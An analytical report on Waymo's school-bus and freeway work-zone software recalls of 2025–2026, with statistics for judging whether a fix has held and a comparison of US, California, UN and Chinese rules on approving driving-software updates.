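These two aims came into conflict after the release of August 20, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The release changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, and Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The feature for making way was older than the release but hadn't caused this behaviour before.

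The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault happened on September 22. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo's field monitoring found the event, and nobody issued a citation. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped in a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down its other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency learned of this from a media report and began an investigation on October 17. Waymo gives no location for its September 22 event, so it is unclear whether the two accounts describe the same car.

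In October, Waymo's engineers looked into a rise in such events and identified the cause. On October 30, the Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, a correction outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from November 5 to 17, "following successful validation", but did not describe the validation. The installation was completed eight weeks after the first known event.

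The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by November 19. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On November 24, Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall. Waymo's Safety Board decided on December 2 to issue a recall, after reviewing data on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the hotfix. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the updates had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*.

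### Cases that the stated cause doesn't cover

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and November 11, 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* The recall covers only software from August 20 onwards, so if Waymo is right about when the fault began, the earliest Atlanta cases must have had a different cause.

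The number of citations also suggests more than one cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all for events between September 25 and November 14. By December 5 the two school districts had counted 26 cases, 20 of them in Austin, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the cars had at least two ways of illegally passing a school bus, and the recall report describes one of them. However, some of the other 14 cases may not have led to a citation, or Waymo may not have traced them yet. Video from Atlanta shows cars crossing a double yellow line at least three times to get round a bus. A car might do that because its software has classified it as being in the bus's way, or has mistaken the bus for a parked vehicle.

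The dates of the 12 citations are some evidence that the hotfix worked. The last was for an event on November 14, three days before Waymo finished installing the hotfix, so that car may not have had the new software yet. The Robot Report describes five Austin violations that came after Waymo had assured the district that it had issued updates, and those cars may not have had the new software either. The 20th Austin case is harder to explain this way, because the district said the citation came after Waymo had declared the problem fixed.

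The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but NHTSA's later inquiry into the remedy covers 2,895. Neither Waymo nor The Straits Times, which reported the lower figure, explains the difference. A recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 systems of the same generation, so the fleet as a whole hadn't shrunk. Most likely, Waymo retired 172 of the recalled vehicles, or about 6%, during the year, and the inquiry covers only those still in service. The difference has no bearing on whether the fix worked.

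### The car that asked for help

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, has been examining the Austin cases. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one case. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause.

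At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the hotfix was complete, an empty Waymo car met a school bus on an undivided road with several lanes. The bus was picking up students on the far side, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The weather was clear and it was daylight. The Waymo car was the first vehicle traveling in its direction to stop. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

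The hotfix could hardly have prevented this. It was meant to stop the car from prioritizing another vehicle's progress over the school bus rule, but this time the car moved because a person had told it that the rule didn't apply. Better training for agents might help, as might software that keeps the car stopped while its cameras show a stop arm. Waymo might also ask why the car needed to check such a clear case with a person.

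The incident happened during the hours when the district had asked Waymo not to operate, so Waymo was still running at least some cars then. Two days later, according to the district, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route in Austin.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on December 3. It wanted Waymo to explain the role of remote staff at stopped school buses and the criteria they or the software could use to decide to proceed. NHTSA also defined the system under investigation to include anything off the vehicle that contributes to its driving. Waymo's recall report, filed a week later, doesn't mention remote assistance.

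### The recall query and Waymo's reply

NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into the remedy, on November 6, 2026, because "a majority of incidents" had occurred after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true. If all the later incidents happened between mid-November 2025 and March 2026, the hotfix was not enough, but some later change may have worked. Waymo's reply is therefore evidence about its current software but doesn't show that the original remedy was adequate.

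The number of later incidents isn't public, but the word "majority" implies a rough minimum. If NHTSA is counting the same events as the two school districts, there were about 25 before the hotfix was complete, so there must have been more than 25 afterwards. That would average at least 1.7 a week over the roughly 15 school weeks before April. Austin alone averaged 1.5 a week before late November, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*. If NHTSA started from only the 13 events that Waymo had traced to the fault, the minimum falls to 14. A larger fleet would also have met more buses, so the software could have improved somewhat even if the number of violations stayed the same.

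### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. It added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September. The table combines Waymo's June recall report, published by NHTSA, with later statements by California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which regulates driverless cars in the state. The counts for October and November come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which describes Waymo's latest filings.

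| Date in 2026 | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 | One car passed ramp-closure signs and entered a planned work zone in Phoenix | Waymo lists no immediate action |
| April 19 | Five more cars did the same | Waymo restricted freeway driving while it put operational measures in place |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, until it could find and correct the causes |
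| June 16–29 | – | Waymo installed new software and began returning to freeways on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Eight closed-lane events | Waymo continued its freeway service |
| November 9 | Three more closed-lane events | California banned driverless freeway operation on November 11, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city the same day |

A passenger told CBS News that, in one of the May events, the car sped up despite construction signs and lights, and that police chased it before it left the highway (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

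Waymo's first response, in April, mainly concerned planned and announced closures. These measures might have kept the cars out of the Phoenix work zones. They would help much less in the Bay Area, where the cars drove between cones standing in front of them. Cars were back on freeways by May 18, so Waymo imposed the April restrictions, put its measures in place and allowed freeway driving again within four weeks.

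In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman objects that Waymo took no apparent action after the first event on April 11. He argues that a company that put safety first would have begun investigating that day. The recall report covers the meetings of senior committees, so it would not necessarily mention engineers who were already studying the recording. But driving into a closed work zone is serious enough that one event could justify restricting the cars, and five more followed eight days later.

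The June recall covered every Waymo system capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo said the cars had put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The new software was meant to recognise work zones better, give them a higher priority and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote staff could help more if a car entered a work zone.

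Waymo updated its cars quickly. On June 12 it reported a remedy still in development, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), and four days later it began installing one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, four days before the last car had the update. Presumably only updated cars returned to freeways, although Waymo doesn't say so.

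On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active work zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, in which police vehicles slow or stop all traffic behind them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV found the repeated incursions posed an "imminent hazard to public safety."

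The DMV pointed out that the November events came after an earlier restriction and the corrective actions after May. It won't lift the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On November 19 it filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles, and said it was still developing the remedy.

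The new filing apparently lists no events in the 14 weeks after June 25 and then 11 in under six weeks, which makes the case harder to interpret. This pattern would be very unusual if events were equally likely on any day after the return. Several cars can fail in the same work zone, but even if there were only four independent events, the chance that all four would fall in the last 40 of 138 days is under 1%. Something may have changed around October, such as the software, the routes or the amount of night work, or Waymo may simply have started its search of the logs at October 1. If a later release brought the fault back, the June fix worked for a time and the later failures were a regression, which calls for a different correction from a fix that never worked.

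### When one good behaviour overrides another

Both recall reports describe a car that did something desirable at the wrong moment because its software put that aim ahead of a more important one. In one report the car was making way for a bus, and in the other it was steering clear of a hazard on a freeway.

In a simple model, an update can cause this without changing anything about school buses. Suppose the car compares penalties, with 10 points for holding up a priority vehicle and 4 points for passing a bus that has its lights flashing. If p is the probability that the car is in the way, staying has an expected penalty of 10p points and going has a penalty of 4, so the car goes when p exceeds 0.4. Beside a typical stopped bus, the old prediction method estimates p at 0.2 and the car stays, while the new method estimates it at 0.6 and the car goes. The 4-point penalty was too low all along,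 but nobody would have noticed until the predictions changed. Waymo hasn't said that its software works this way, although the model fits its account of the August release.

In the model, raising the penalty to 8 points would keep the car in place until p exceeds 0.8, so some violations would remain. A fixed rule against moving while the lights are flashing would prevent those too, provided that the car knows the lights are flashing. In the January case, the agent had just wrongly told the car that they weren't, so a rule that relied on the agent's answer would have let the car go.

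Tests of one requirement at a time can miss such conflicts. A car may pass every school-bus test with nobody waiting behind it, and every test of making way with no stop arm present. Twenty behaviours that could conflict form 190 pairs, and each pair needs several test scenarios.

Waymo's second recall of November 19 concerns a car that also responded correctly at first and then moved too soon. On May 8, 2026, the car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to. Cross-traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and it pulled out and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. In this case, the car seems not to have retained the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished installing the update for this problem on November 6, six months after the crash, The Straits Times reported.

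### What failed in each case

In the school-bus case, Waymo's account shows that the August release broke something that had worked before. The tests before that release either didn't include a situation in which the software classified the car as blocking a stopped school bus, or included one and didn't reproduce the fault. Waymo hasn't published the tests, so outsiders can't tell which.

Detection worked better. Field monitoring recorded an event about a week after the broad deployment, and engineers had identified the cause by the end of October. But the Atlanta reports dated back to May, and there is no public evidence that they led to a correction before the autumn.

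The diagnosis was probably the weakest part of the response. Waymo found a real cause and may well have removed it, but its cars could also pass school buses for other reasons, including a wrong answer from remote staff. The hotfix also included unspecified "enhancements" to behaviour around school buses, so Waymo had some idea that there was more to correct. It is impossible to say whether training failed, because the remedy may have been a change to the priorities in the code rather than a retrained model. Waymo kept operating, so it never had to decide when to resume. Pausing service in Austin during school hours would have reduced operation by eight hours and ten minutes each school day, but it would have protected children while Waymo found out whether the hotfix worked.

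On the freeways, the April diagnosis was too narrow, as the seven Bay Area cars showed a month later. The June diagnosis is harder to judge. The June remedy may never have covered the November 6 traffic break, which was not a work zone, because Waymo had described better responses to emergency vehicles only for a car that detects it may be in a work zone. The Burlingame incursion looks much more like the fault that Waymo said it had corrected. Waymo calls the circumstances of the closed-lane events unusual, which would suggest gaps in test coverage, but it has not described the circumstances or the tests.

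Waymo also hasn't explained its decision to return on June 25. It may have had good evidence from simulation and many supervised trips past real work zones, or it may have had very little evidence. Its conduct in the autumn is easier to criticise. In the spring it had restricted freeway driving after six events, and again after seven more. In the autumn, if AutoSpies' figures are right, there were eight events by November 6, and the cars were still driving on freeways on November 9, when three more occurred. Some restriction was apparently in place, since the DMV mentioned one, but it didn't prevent those three events.

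### How to tell whether a fix has held

A fix for how cars behave around stopped school buses should be measured per encounter, meaning each time a car comes to a school bus that has stopped with its signals on. Mileage is a poor measure because Waymo's cars drove about 2 million miles a week in October 2025, and at that rate a ten-week summer holiday would have added 20 million miles with hardly any encounters. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters for each vehicle and the software version in each incident, which would let it calculate failure rates before and after each software change. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has made the figures public.

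By the rule of three, n encounters without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If Waymo's cars in Austin encounter 500 stopped buses in a school week, the pre-recall average of 1.5 violations a week would be a failure rate of 0.3%.

| Encounters without a failure | School weeks | Upper bound on the failure rate | Compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.6% | Twice as high |
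| 1,000 | 2 | 0.3% | The same |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.03% | A tenth |
| 100,000 | 200 | 0.003% | A hundredth |

The figure of 500 is invented, but the number of weeks in the table doesn't depend on it. At 1.5 violations a week, it takes two school weeks without a violation to show that the rate has fallen at all, and 20 to show that it has fallen by 90%.

When Peña said in early December 2025 that the cars were better than human drivers, at most 12 school days had passed in Austin since the hotfix was complete, allowing for Thanksgiving. At the old rate, there would have been an average of 3.6 violations in that time, and the district reported one. If the rate hadn't changed, there would still be a 13% or so chance of seeing one or none, or about 25% if the schools closed for the whole holiday week. The Austin reports couldn't support his claim. Waymo may have had better evidence from simulation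 or other cities, but it hasn't published any.

Waymo's statement of November 2026 is much stronger. The period from the start of April to November 9 had roughly 20 school weeks, leaving out the summer holiday, and at the old rate Austin alone would have had about 30 violations. If the cars met as many buses as before and every violation led to a citation, having none would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen by at least 90%.

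Those conditions may not hold. Waymo's first event, on September 22, 2025, did not lead to a citation. If cameras and police officers catch only half of the violations, the same record shows a reduction of at least 80%. Waymo might also have moved its cars away from school routes, which would protect children but wouldn't show that the software had improved. The 20 weeks probably cover several releases. If the current release has been in service for only five weeks, its clean record shows a reduction of only about 60%.

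Waymo could check the count by comparing a month of video from the districts' bus cameras with its own logs and looking for buses that its cars had passed without recognising. The count should include every encounter in which a remote agent gave the answer, because an agent's mistake endangers a child in the road as much as the software's does. Engineers would also have to check that the corrected cars still make way for ambulances.

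Freeway closures need a further adjustment, because cars that pass the same closure tend to succeed or fail together. The 13 incursions in the spring happened on only three dates. If m cars pass each closure, and ρ measures from 0 to 1 how alike their results are, then n passes are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose 3,000 passes without a failure took place at 300 closures, with ten cars at each, and ρ is 0.5. They are worth about 545 independent passes, so the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.55% rather than 0.1%. Waymo's supervised freeway tests will therefore be more informative if the cars visit many different work zones than if they drive past the same cones all night. The specialists should also record every time they take over near a closure, or a car that was about to enter one could count as a success.

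## What regulators require before and after an update

No US regulator had to approve Waymo's school-bus hotfix or its June freeway update before the company sent them to its cars, though US agencies have strong powers once something has gone wrong. Authorities in some other countries have more control over software changes. The practical questions for a retrained driving policy are when someone outside the company learns of it and whether that person can reject it.

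### Approval before release

NHTSA does not approve vehicle technology in advance. The agency told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that manufacturers certify their own vehicles against its standards, and that it investigates possible defects afterwards. Those standards mostly cover equipment, and none tests how well software drives, so a retrained driving policy could comply with all of them and still drive past stopped school buses. NHTSA's recent proposals would not change this, because they also concern equipment. The agency plans to adapt its standards on gear shifting, wipers, defrosters and lamps to cars without manual controls. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a similar proposal on brakes.

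California requires a permit. Under rules the state's DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial service. A light vehicle must cover 50,000 miles in each phase, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV must then be satisfied that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The rules don't define "unreasonable risk", as Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) points out, so the DMV has wide discretion.

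Once a company has its permit, it needs prior approval for only seven kinds of change. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists them:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on driving in fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

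New driving software is not on the list. Waymo would need approval to enter a neighbourhood outside its permitted area, but not to replace the driving software in every car it runs in the state.

An application for one of the seven changes must include an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, 25,000 miles of testing on public roads. Twenty test cars each driving 150 miles a day would cover that distance in just over eight days. The DMV then has 30 business days to say whether the application is complete, and 30 more to list any deficiencies, so the review may well take longer than the driving.

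Countries with type approval check a vehicle's design before anyone may sell the vehicle. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 applies this system to fully automated vehicles. The UN rules of June 2026 include a regulation that would apply it more widely. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists that regulation as number 185. UN regulations enter into force unless enough countries object within six months (European Commission, 2025), so this one should take effect around the start of 2027.

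In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it meets a standard based on careful and competent human drivers. The Act still needs detailed regulations, which will have to settle when a software update needs a new authorisation. The government has aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

China has the strictest written rule. In 2021 its industry ministry told carmakers not to add or update automated driving functions through software updates without approval. Read literally, this covers every retrained driving policy. But the ministry wrote the rule for carmakers, and China's robotaxi companies operate largely under permits from individual cities, which can set their own conditions.

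### Notice of a change

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates for vehicles in general. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that an authority has assessed how the manufacturer manages updates. For each update, the manufacturer must work out and record whether the update will change anything the authority approved. If it will, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval or require a new one. Otherwise, the manufacturer can send the update without asking the authority.

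Requiring developers to report updates that change an approved property works well when the property is easy to measure. After an update to the brake controller, engineers can check whether the stopping distance is still within the approved limit. A retrained driving policy is harder to classify, because it could change the car's behaviour in any situation. If the approval describes the driving only broadly, for example as "yields to cyclists", a developer could honestly conclude that nothing approved has changed and not report the update to the authority.

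Regulation 156 also requires that a car can restore its previous software, or enter a safe state, if an update fails to install. This helps with an interrupted download, but does not address a driving policy that installs correctly and drives badly.

Under the same system, approved software can carry an identification number, so an inspector can check whether a car is running an approved version. In September 2026 a UN working party was still discussing how to write these numbers into its other vehicle regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed changes to GRVA/2026/27*.

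Chinese carmakers have to file their updates with the government before sending them out. In February 2025 the industry ministry and the market regulator tightened these rules and told carmakers not to use updates to conceal defects.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant for a testing permit to state the software version in each test car, but the state's deployment rules don't require this for cars in commercial service. The DMV can request the version when it investigates an incident. It can also suspend a permit if a company doesn't report certain changes to its application within ten business days. If those include changes to the safety case, a company might have to report a retraining that made its safety case inaccurate, but the rules don't specify this.

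California requires manufacturers to certify that they will make updates available at least once a year, or as necessary to improve safety, and in time for any change in traffic law. A manufacturer must also prevent a customer's car from driving itself until it has installed any available update that the manufacturer has "fully validated and released". The manufacturer decides when an update is fully validated and released.

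### A required safety case

Every permit application in California must now include a description of the safety case. It has to cover functional safety, the safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operations, and include 14 core elements. One element is how the company tests its system and deals with failed tests, and another is how remote staff help the cars, including the average and maximum delay on the connection. The DMV may ask outside experts to help with the review.

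The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the department asks for a description because the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV doesn't prescribe a single standard, since several recognised approaches exist, but companies must explain which ones they used. According to Covington, some commenters objected that California was asking for more than industry definitions such as the one in UL 4600, but the DMV rejected the objection. A reviewer could tell from a description that a company has no method for finding unusual bicycles in its logs, but could not tell that engineers had misread 12 of their 300 test results.

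A company must renew its testing permit every two years and resubmit its safety case each time, but a deployment permit does not expire. The DMV says that manufacturers must refine a safety case throughout the system's life. But a company that makes none of the seven listed changes never has to apply again, so it could retrain its driving policy repeatedly without submitting a new description.

The UN regulation relies more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests, as Japan's representative explained in a session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks. Manufacturers must have theirs audited, and their test environments, including simulators, must meet strict credibility criteria, UN News (2026) reports.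 An authority that has audited the process has some reason to trust the next update, but, as with Waymo's safety framework, a bad release can still pass a sound process.

US federal law does not require a safety case. NHTSA has long invited companies to publish voluntary self-assessments, which tend to be high-level descriptions. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* describes AV STEP, which NHTSA proposed in January 2025, as a voluntary framework for evaluation and oversight. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026.

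The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case, according to BillTrack50 (2026). A subcommittee advanced it 12 to 11 in February 2026, and Congress Docket shows no later step. Michael Brooks, director of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a hearing on the draft that companies would not have to submit these cases routinely to NHTSA, Smart Cities Dive reported. A safety case that stays in the company's files would mainly help investigators after a crash.

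The bill would also override state restrictions, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026). If it overrode California's, the DMV could lose the powers it used to take Waymo's driverless cars off freeways. A broader vehicle-safety bill has moved further through the House, passing the full committee by 48 votes to 1. Consumer Reports welcomed its provisions on matters such as car doors and misleading claims about automation, but did not list safety cases among them.

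The parallel UN regulation for countries outside the type-approval system, which include the US and China, also calls for a safety case, but it takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking (Sidley, 2026). NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US position, including on possible domestic action, but that does not commit it to adopting the rule. China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that her country had based a more detailed national regulation on the draft.

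### Reports from cars in service

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The agency kept the order in 2025 but removed requirements it considered unnecessary or duplicative, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Introduces New Automated Vehicle Framework*. It has also planned a permanent rule that would largely replace the order. California requires companies to send the DMV the same reports for crashes in the state, and would keep requiring them under the order's June 2025 terms if NHTSA dropped the order.

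Crash reports do not include cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. California has partly filled that gap by allowing police officers, since July 1, 2026, to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks the driving as dangerous. In Atlanta, the courts could not process ordinary traffic citations for driverless cars in 2025, so police mailed Waymo notices with a $1,000 fine for each school-bus violation.

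The DMV also receives quarterly reports of each car's mileage and of incidents in which a car blocked a lane and someone had to move it. The rule requires mileage by vehicle but not by software version. If it required both, the DMV could compare the rate of incidents before and after an update without relying on the company's analysis. It could soon notice a doubling in blocked lanes, for example, though not in serious crashes.

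### Why a recall can follow the repair

Under US law, a manufacturer that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must report it to NHTSA within five working days, notify the owners and provide a free remedy. The duty arises because the cars had the defect, so it still applies if the manufacturer has already repaired them. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall 15 days after the last car received the hotfix. In an earlier case, in which cars had hit chains and gates, Waymo finished updating the cars on December 26, 2024, and issued the recall in May 2025.

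Even though there is nothing left to install, such a recall puts the defect, its cause and the remedy on the public record, and it gives NHTSA a stated remedy to check. If a company could correct a defect silently, outsiders might never learn of it, and so would have no reason to ask whether the correction worked.

The five-day limit runs from the manufacturer's own decision that there is a defect, which makes it less strict than it sounds. NHTSA can argue that the manufacturer should have decided sooner. It can also investigate and, after giving the manufacturer a chance to respond, order a recall. Most manufacturers file before NHTSA orders one.

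NHTSA doesn't test or approve a remedy before the manufacturer sends it out. It checks later, in a recall query, whether the recall covered the right vehicles and whether the remedy worked. If the remedy was inadequate, NHTSA can press for another recall or order further action. The query into Waymo's school-bus remedy began almost a year after the company had finished installing it. A delay that long is a serious weakness because a fleet may receive several new versions in the meantime, and the agency may be examining software that no car still runs.

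### Restrictions and suspensions

The DMV can act faster. Its 2026 rules let it limit the number of cars, where and when they drive, or the types of road and weather they drive in. It can also require a person in the car. It can impose these restrictions at once, even if nobody has been hurt, when it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep driving while it investigates. The freeway ban of November 11 followed incidents in which no collisions were reported.

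A company has five days to request a hearing, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have the restriction lifted, the company must submit data showing that it has addressed the problem. Local emergency officials can act faster by declaring an area off limits, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes. That could help in a sudden flood if an official knows about the water before the cars reach it.

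California also links its powers to federal recalls. A company must send the DMV a copy of its defect report on the day it files with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend the affected vehicles while a recall of their automated driving system remains open. The DMV evidently doesn't use this power every time, since Waymo's flooded-road recall seems to have been open for months without leading to a suspension. A company faces a much lower risk of suspension if it repairs its cars before filing, so the rule may encourage companies to make repairs quickly but also to delay deciding that there is a defect.

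### One retrained policy under three regimes

Version 1 of the invented developer's software, from the earlier sections, passes cyclists too closely, and the retrained version 2 waits behind them. The table shows what the developer must do under US federal law, in California, and in a country that applies UN Regulations 156 and 185.

| | US federal law | California | UN regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
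| Who must hear of version 2 before release | Nobody | Nobody, if it makes none of the seven listed changes | The approval authority, if version 2 affects what it approved |
| When the developer must report the close passes | Within five working days of deciding that they are a safety defect | The same day it reports to NHTSA | When they count as a reportable occurrence |
| Evidence | A description of the defect, the vehicles and the remedy | A copy of the federal report, and answers to any questions from the DMV | Updated approval documents, with new tests if the authority wants them |
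| Who may refuse version 2 in advance | Nobody | Nobody | The approval authority, if it has to extend the approval |
| Who may act afterwards | NHTSA, through an investigation, a recall query or an order | The DMV, through a restriction or suspension | The approval authority, which can withdraw the approval |

In all three, the developer is the first to decide whether the close passes are a defect, or whether version 2 changes anything that an authority approved. If it gets this wrong, the outside check may never begin.

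If version 2 also raised the car's top speed from 45 to 65 mph, the developer would need approval in California for the higher speed, along with an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles. It could release version 2 at once to benefit cyclists, keeping the 45 mph cap until the DMV approves the higher speed. If the developer had built the two changes so that they could not be separated, it would have to delay the correction.

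### Should a regulator approve every update?

The best argument for prior approval is that developers have repeatedly been wrong about their own fixes, and the people at risk include children who never agreed to take part. Developers also gain from an early release, while an outside reviewer has no launch date to meet and could ask about behaviour that the engineers weren't trying to change. In August 2025, a reviewer might have asked Waymo how its new prediction method affected cars stopped for school buses.

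US critics of self-certification have mostly argued about the first deployment, not each update. AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390* reports that the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, a truckers' group, objects that the SELF DRIVE Act would not require the government to verify a safety case before deployment. China's industry ministry has extended such a requirement to updates.

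The better argument against reviewing updates before release is that review also delays corrections, and people may get hurt while they wait. Covington warns manufacturers that they may have to allow for regulatory lead time even under California's narrower list. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's 2025 framework, as quoted by Legis1, aims to "unleash innovation by removing unnecessary regulatory barriers", but innovation is a weak reason to skip a safety check.

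Suppose a review takes D weeks, and the update would prevent h dangerous events a week. Let p be the chance that the update has a serious hidden fault, q the chance that reviewers find it, and H the number of equally dangerous events it would otherwise cause before the operator withdrew it. The review prevents more harm than it causes only if

pqH > Dh.

In the earlier example, the cyclist update prevents about 600 close passes a week, so a six-week review allows about 3,600 that the update would have prevented. If one update in 20 has a hidden fault that would cause 2,000 events, and reviewers find half of such faults, the review prevents only 50 events on average and is clearly not worthwhile. For an update that prevents five events a week, the same delay allows only 30, so the review is worthwhile. The case for review is even stronger for an update that only makes the ride smoother, because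 delaying it allows no extra events.

The value of q is the hardest to defend. Reviewers who read only the developer's simulation results will miss any fault that the simulator misses. To find it, they would need their own scenarios, access to the software and people who understand learned driving policies. The DMV seems to recognise that it can't repeat a developer's analysis, since it settled for a description of the evidence and may call in outside experts.

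These objections count against requiring approval for every update, but they don't justify telling regulators nothing. A developer could notify the regulator on the day it starts rolling out each release, giving the software version, the reason for the change, the new failures in its regression tests and the plan for withdrawing the update if necessary. This wouldn't delay any corrections, and it would let NHTSA or the DMV match later incidents to a version and ask about a worrying result while only a tenth of the fleet had the update.

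Prior approval makes most sense after a fix has failed, because the developer's judgement on that fault has proved unreliable. California's freeway ban works this way, since only the DMV can lift it. Until it does, the ban also keeps the old software from repeating the fault on the state's freeways, so the delay mainly inconveniences riders.

The outcome still depends on how much evidence the DMV demands, and the agency has announced no figure. If the software passed 300 separate closures without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three at 95% confidence. A fleet that met 500 closures a week could then have up to five incursions a week.
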